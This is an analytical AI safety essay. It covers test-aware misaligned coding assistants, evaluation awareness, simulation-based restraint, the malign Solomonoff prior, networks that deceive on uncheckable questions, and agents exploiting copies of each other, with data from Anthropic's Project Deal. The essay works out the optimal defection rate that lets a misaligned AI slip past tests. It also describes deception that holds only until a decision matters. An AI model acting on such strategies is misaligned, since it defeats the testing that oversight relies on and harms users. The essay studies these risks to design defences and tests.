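If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random 1% of the time, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The odds that an assistant with a clean record was misaligned would then be less than 1 to 20,000.

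An assistant that reasons strategically would choose its own rate, p. Suppose it can't distinguish tests from real use, gains 1 each time it writes insecure code in real use, and gains nothing otherwise. Its expected gain is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p,

which is greatest when p is 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it writes insecure code about 10 times. A clean record lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to about 27%. But the tests still prevent most of the harm, since without them a misaligned assistant would write insecure code all 10,000 times.

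Small rewards for good behaviour make a large difference here too. If each honest use were worth at least 1/1,001 as much to the assistant as an insecure one, its best policy would be never to write insecure code, because it would lose all 10,000 uses if it were caught once.

An assistant that always recognised tests would pass them all, so its results would leave the probability that it was misaligned at 50%. The possibility of being tested restrains an assistant in real use only if it suspects then that it may be in a test. The calculation also assumes that the company notices every piece of insecure code.

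Language models do voice such suspicions. Habdank cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models often showed in their written reasoning that they were aware of being evaluated. This awareness made them less likely to misbehave covertly than they were without it. In separate tests, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real.

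Habdank proposes to make the suspicion permanent by teaching AIs a worldview called Simulation Theology. In this worldview, the universe is a simulation whose operator sees everything and uses human lives as training data. If humanity died out, the operator would have no reason to keep running the simulation, and the AI would end when the simulation did. Habdank presents the proposal as a hypothesis to test and acknowledges that the most misaligned systems may be the least receptive to the worldview, or may go along with it without believing it.

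Researchers can already give models new beliefs and observe the effects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what will earn a reward.

A possible test can influence an AI in much the same way as a possible simulator, because in both cases the AI suspects that someone has arranged what it sees and will reward or penalise its response. But the AI has much better evidence for tests, because developers openly run them. The coding assistant could work out that 1,000 of its 11,000 tasks are tests, and so assign a probability of about 9% to being in one. All of these tasks take place in the same world, so Elga's rule for indistinguishable agents applies, and the assistant doesn't have to decide how to weigh worlds with different numbers of copies.

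Tests also have consequences in base reality, since developers may retrain an AI that fails or decide not to release it. An AI that weighed each possibility by its stakes would have to take a test seriously, even if it could ignore a small simulation run by a distant civilisation. It can also read what its developers want, but would have to guess what a distant simulator wants. Better behaviour in suspected tests is therefore only weak evidence that a powerful AI would spare humanity in exchange for 10 planets it had never seen.

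## Should designers treat this exploitation as a default risk?

Some researchers say that exploitation by modelling happens by default, and others doubt that it will ever matter. Both can be right, because people use "default" to mean different things:

- exploitation happens unless somebody prevents it;
- designers should assume that a system is vulnerable until they have evidence that it isn't;
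- exploitation will probably do serious harm in practice.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as with water pipes. In a hard frost, an uninsulated pipe freezes unless somebody intervenes. If a town has a hard frost only once in fifty years, a pipe there probably won't freeze in the next ten. The town may still require builders to insulate pipes, because insulation costs little and a burst pipe can ruin a house.

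Yudkowsky describes what happens to an AI that meets his conditions for anthropic capture, but leaves open how many AIs will meet them. Kosoy's claim that the problem threatens any powerful Cartesian agent that prefers simple explanations is conditional in the same way. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth writes that a security mindset, the habit of assuming that attackers can exploit a flaw before anyone has shown how, would have been a faster way to take the argument seriously. Wyeth recommends precautions even while guessing that the Solomonoff prior isn't malign in practice.

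### Why distant simulators might be a danger

A capable AI can start thinking about simulators without receiving a message from one, because people came up with the idea themselves and an AI that learns from their writing will encounter it. But considering an argument doesn't mean accepting it. In the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a commenter asked Kosoy whether someone who studied other universes for long enough would end up on the attackers' side and, if not, why a smart AI would. If a person could invent a theory that resists the attack, an AI could invent one too, or read about it.

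Kosoy again answered that people know too little about other universes to judge the attackers' story. If so, today's scepticism is weak evidence about what a much more knowledgeable AI would conclude, and nobody can yet check Kosoy's prediction. Kosoy warns against relying on an AI's ignorance of the subject, because such a safeguard fails once the AI becomes capable enough.

The other reason for concern is that a single successful exploitation could have very large effects. Xu describes a desperate measure that Christiano once suggested, in which humanity uses the Solomonoff prior to construct the goals of an AI that will control the entire future. Distant agents would care about influencing this decision more than almost any other, so Xu expects the AI to end up with the goals of agents in some simulated universe. Those goals might include a small share of human values if the agents had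 struck bargains with other civilisations.

Agents that took over one world this way could use it to influence others. Xu isn't sure whether this would make much difference, since each additional world might add little to the agents' weight in the prior.

Even an unlikely attack could justify a precaution because so much is at stake. If an attack would destroy everything humanity might achieve, a precaution that uses up a millionth of that is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of an attack by more than one in a million. But the same reasoning applies to many far-fetched dangers, and designers can't take precautions against all of them. They need some reason to think a particular precaution works, and trying to stop an AI from thinking about simulators may not work.

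Christiano thinks the problem arises mainly when a predictor is much weaker than the agents in its own hypotheses, a situation designers should avoid anyway. He argues that a predictor that finds and runs a program much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly, since it could have used that power to be smarter. Kosoy objected that the predictor only reasons about what an attacker would do, without running the attacker, and that this needn't waste computing power. The objection applies to Matolcsi's Oracle, which reasons about simulators in general terms. Christiano agreed that reasoning about the attacker was better than running it, but still thought it a bad way to learn about the world, because a good predictor would learn directly whatever the agents in its hypotheses had learned.

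One cause for concern would be an AI whose forecasts become less accurate, and skew in a consistent direction, when a question seems momentous. Developers could test for this by asking questions that seem to decide the fate of a civilisation but whose answers they already know. Equally accurate forecasts on momentous and trivial questions would be reassuring, but only if the AI couldn't tell that developers were testing it.

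### The prior inside a neural network

Xu notes that Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to neural networks. Training searches a vast range of networks for one that fits the data. Many networks fit, and the training method favours some over others, so it acts as an implicit prior.

Christiano calls this prior wrong because it doesn't match what people believe before they see the data. For example, people take seriously only explanations of the world that account for their own existence and in which their actions matter. That rules out most explanations a random program could produce.

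A poor prior does little harm once there is enough data to outweigh it. When data are limited, an agent that thinks about which explanations are plausible can predict better than the prior does. Training may therefore produce a network that contains such an agent, because this is easier than learning the facts directly. The agent might predict well only as a means to some unrelated goal. If so, it would have no reason to keep its predictions accurate once nobody can check them.

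Suppose developers train a network on questions whose answers people can check. One possible network tells the truth, and another gives whatever answer a checker would accept. Both get every training question right and differ only on questions that people can't check, so the training data doesn't favour either one. If the training method favours the second network by 10 bits, that network is about 1,000 times as likely to emerge.

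The neural network argument and the story about simulators both rely on the claim that the easiest way to predict well involves an agent that behaves well until a decision matters to it. But the neural network argument doesn't involve a distant civilisation, copies or doubt about whether the world is real, so objections about the resources needed to simulate universes don't weaken it. Evidence for it also isn't evidence that distant civilisations attack anyone. The agent would be inside a network that developers can examine and retrain. By the working definition, it would exploit people if its success depended on modelling what they can check.

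Christiano is unsure how serious the problem is but sees a reasonable chance that it will matter in practice. His preferred solution is to give the original system a better prior, so that no agent inside it can predict better than it does.

Developers can test for this problem by asking a model questions that seem impossible to check, such as the results of unpublished experiments, and comparing its answers with the truth. A sharp drop in honesty on those questions would be a bad sign, but a drop in accuracy alone might only mean that the questions are harder.

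### Would an AI doubt its own reasoning?

In the comments under Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Christiano and Yudkowsky briefly discuss the related danger that an AI could imagine a hostile superintelligence in so much detail that the imagined mind escapes and takes control.

Christiano found this risk "really unconcerning". He thought it could happen only if ordinary AI development were so slow that speculating about aliens was a better way to create a powerful mind. He also expected an AI with that much computing power to think about how to think. The risk then depends on whether the AI judges its own reliability correctly, a problem designers have to solve anyway.

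Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that its designers had deliberately limited. Such an AI might be capable of far more than its goals lead it to do. A hostile mind inside it could be dangerous even if it were smaller than the AI, because nothing would limit what that mind tried to do. Yudkowsky thought that designers who built such an AI and ignored this problem should expect disaster.

Christiano's point about reliability also applies to the Oracle. In the earlier example, the Oracle was 99% sure that it was simulated, and its forecasts of approval were 21% for war and 79% for surrender. Suppose it now thinks the argument that it is simulated has only a 50% chance of being sound, and otherwise takes its world to be real. Its forecast for war becomes 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2, or about 58%, and its forecast for surrender becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 45%. War now has the higher forecast, so the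 humans would keep their territory. The forecast for surrender is higher only if the Oracle is more than about 59% sure that it is simulated.

However, an AI usually learns how far to trust its reasoning by finding out when it was wrong, and it can't learn this way whether it is in a simulation that looks normal until an important decision. Designers could at least test the AI on questions people can already answer, and measure how often it is right when a long abstract argument leads it to a surprising conclusion. If it were badly overconfident in these tests, that would be a reason to worry about its advice on any subject.

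Christiano also thought that concerns which sound crazy to AI researchers need stronger support than others, because a few bad ones could discredit everyone who works on AI safety. Yudkowsky agreed that this danger wouldn't be high on the list of things to explain to sceptics. That is a judgement about persuasion, and designers could guard against a danger without discussing it publicly.

### Doubts about practical importance

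Wyeth isn't sure whether the malign prior argument is relevant to AI alignment or purely academic. Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, says that probably none of it matters in the real world, "at least in the intermediate term", because more ordinary problems come first. It is hard to build an Oracle that tells the truth, and dangerous to base decisions on its predictions of what people will observe. For example, if officials hide the losses from a disastrous war, an Oracle might correctly predict that the President will approve of the war ten years later.

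These are judgements by people who know the argument well, but neither is based on measurement. Matolcsi wrote in November 2024 and Wyeth in April 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since then, so the intermediate term may be shorter than it seemed.

The reviewer who thought that enough data would usually remove the problem also argues against treating it as a separate research topic. The exceptions are cases where the predictions affect the world, and Solomonoff's method already fails in those cases for other reasons. The reviewer expects the problem to disappear once researchers know how to build predictors that handle them.

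Christiano couldn't see why the problem would change if designers replaced Solomonoff's method with one based on a reflective oracle. Training on the right examples might help, but designers would have to find the dangerous decisions in advance or learn from mistakes after release, which they can't do if the first mistake is a catastrophe.

Some precautions make sense whoever is right. People can refuse to take irreversible steps based on a forecast alone, and they can ask an Oracle to explain the events that would lead to the President's approval. Both precautions would protect them from an Oracle that was wrong for ordinary reasons as well as from one that was reasoning about simulators.

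### Norms between distant civilisations

*Acausal normalcy* (Andrew Critch, 2023) argues that people worry too much about attacks by individual civilisations. It discusses acausal trade, in which two agents with no contact each do something the other wants because each can work out what the other will do. Any civilisation that can reason about one distant partner can also reason about many, and ask which rules they would all support. Critch expects these shared norms to matter more than one-to-one deals.

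Critch thinks that civilisations can reach such agreements through arguments about each other, which take much less computation than simulations. The arguments don't have to go on forever, as a result called Payor's Lemma shows. Let x be the statement that everyone respects a certain norm, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose that everyone will respect the norm if they can prove that a proof of x would make x true:

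□(□x → x) → x.

If x is provable, then so is the weaker statement □x → x, and by the supposition x is true. This reasoning proves □x → x, so the supposition applies and x follows. Everyone therefore respects the norm without having to simulate anyone else.

Critch thinks the most likely norms concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, a fence or a national border, which others should cross only with consent. Under these norms, a civilisation should get our consent before it fills our world with copies of itself or its ideas. Critch also suggests that someone who can affect your beliefs should give you true and helpful ones. A civilisation that followed these norms wouldn't manipulate the Oracle.

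A reviewer agreed that distant agents would rely more on abstract reasoning than on simulation, but doubted much of the rest of the argument. The reviewer argued that powerful civilisations have less to fear from others and so less reason to be considerate. They might not think humans are advanced enough to deserve consideration, or might hold our treatment of animals against us. Their norms could also reflect circumstances we know nothing about, such as a widespread hatred of logarithmic spirals. The reviewer also considered searching for proofs impractical outside very simple games.

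Even widely accepted norms would limit attacks only to the extent that potential attackers obeyed them. In Dai's comparison of Predictoria and Adversaria, if one civilisation in a million becomes a simulator, the simulations still outweigh the real planet by a million to one. If norms stopped 99% of those simulators, the odds would still be 10,000 to one. Norms would have to stop all but one in a million of them to make the odds even.

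In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch returns to shared norms and asks what members of very different civilisations would call good or bad if they couldn't communicate and were all trying to give the most common answer. Two people who must meet in Paris without having arranged a place will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower. Critch argues that the most popular answer is easier to predict in a larger group. If each person independently picks the tower with probability 60%, it gets a majority about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

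This could help a target work out which norms distant civilisations share, but it could also help the Oracle work out what most simulators want. An attacker might also agree that deception is bad and still think its own deception is justified. The essay itself takes "lying is bad" to mean that lying counts against a plan, though other considerations can outweigh it.

Critch doesn't offer these norms as a safeguard for AI. Humans often treat each other badly despite having norms, and Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't discover and obey the cosmic ones automatically.

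### When the agents meet

An exploiter that interacts directly with its target doesn't need a theory about other universes, and it can often practise on a copy of the target. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that developers can spread the huge cost of training a model over millions of instances, because software is easy to duplicate. Someone who knows which model a buyer's agent uses can therefore practise against the same model.

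Suppose a seller has 200 possible negotiating tactics, and each has a 2% chance of working on a given model. A tactic picked at random will probably fail, but a seller who first tries all 200 on a copy of the model has a 98% chance of finding at least one that works, because 0.98²⁰⁰ is about 0.02. The seller can then use it on every buyer whose agent runs on that model. This assumes that the buyers' agents behave like the copy. Private instructions from a buyer, or an update to the model, could stop the tactic from working.

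Hammond and colleagues expect "huge advantages" for people who deploy agents that can exploit others by making credible threats or by learning an opponent's weaknesses over repeated encounters. They cite a trading program that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark because this raised its profits. In another study, researchers adapted spoofing, a tactic that misleads other traders, to evade improving detectors. Each adaptation made the spoofing less effective, so detection was useful even when it didn't catch the spoofer.

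Agents sometimes have reasons not to exploit each other. Hammond and colleagues think few real situations are zero-sum, so agents can often gain more by cooperating. Agents built from the same model may also reason that if they act aggressively, their counterparts will too.

#### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides evidence from a real market. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude ask them what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then negotiated for them without consulting them. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods that included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

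Anthropic ran three more markets with the same people and goods. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price, $20.05. An Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, and in another market a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

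The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals 4.06 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that favourable to Opus about 17% of the time.

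The experiment shows that a stronger agent can gain at a weaker one's expense, and that the weaker one may not notice, but it doesn't show that the stronger agent gained by modelling its opponent. Opus might bargain better with anyone. It asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby when Haiku asked $40, and an agent can set a higher opening price without knowing anything about the particular buyer. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to their results.

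A small change to the experiment could test for exploitation by modelling. Before each negotiation, some sellers' agents would practise against a copy of the buyer's agent, and others would practise for just as long against a different agent. If practising against the copy led to higher prices for the same goods, there would be much more reason for concern. If the advantage disappeared when buyers gave their agents private instructions, designers would have a simple defence.

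Hammond and colleagues warn that developers test AI systems in isolation, even though these systems will soon interact with each other. A developer has an exact copy of its own agent and can let another agent practise against it before release. This test is easy to run, so a developer has little excuse for skipping it and assuming that its agent is safe.
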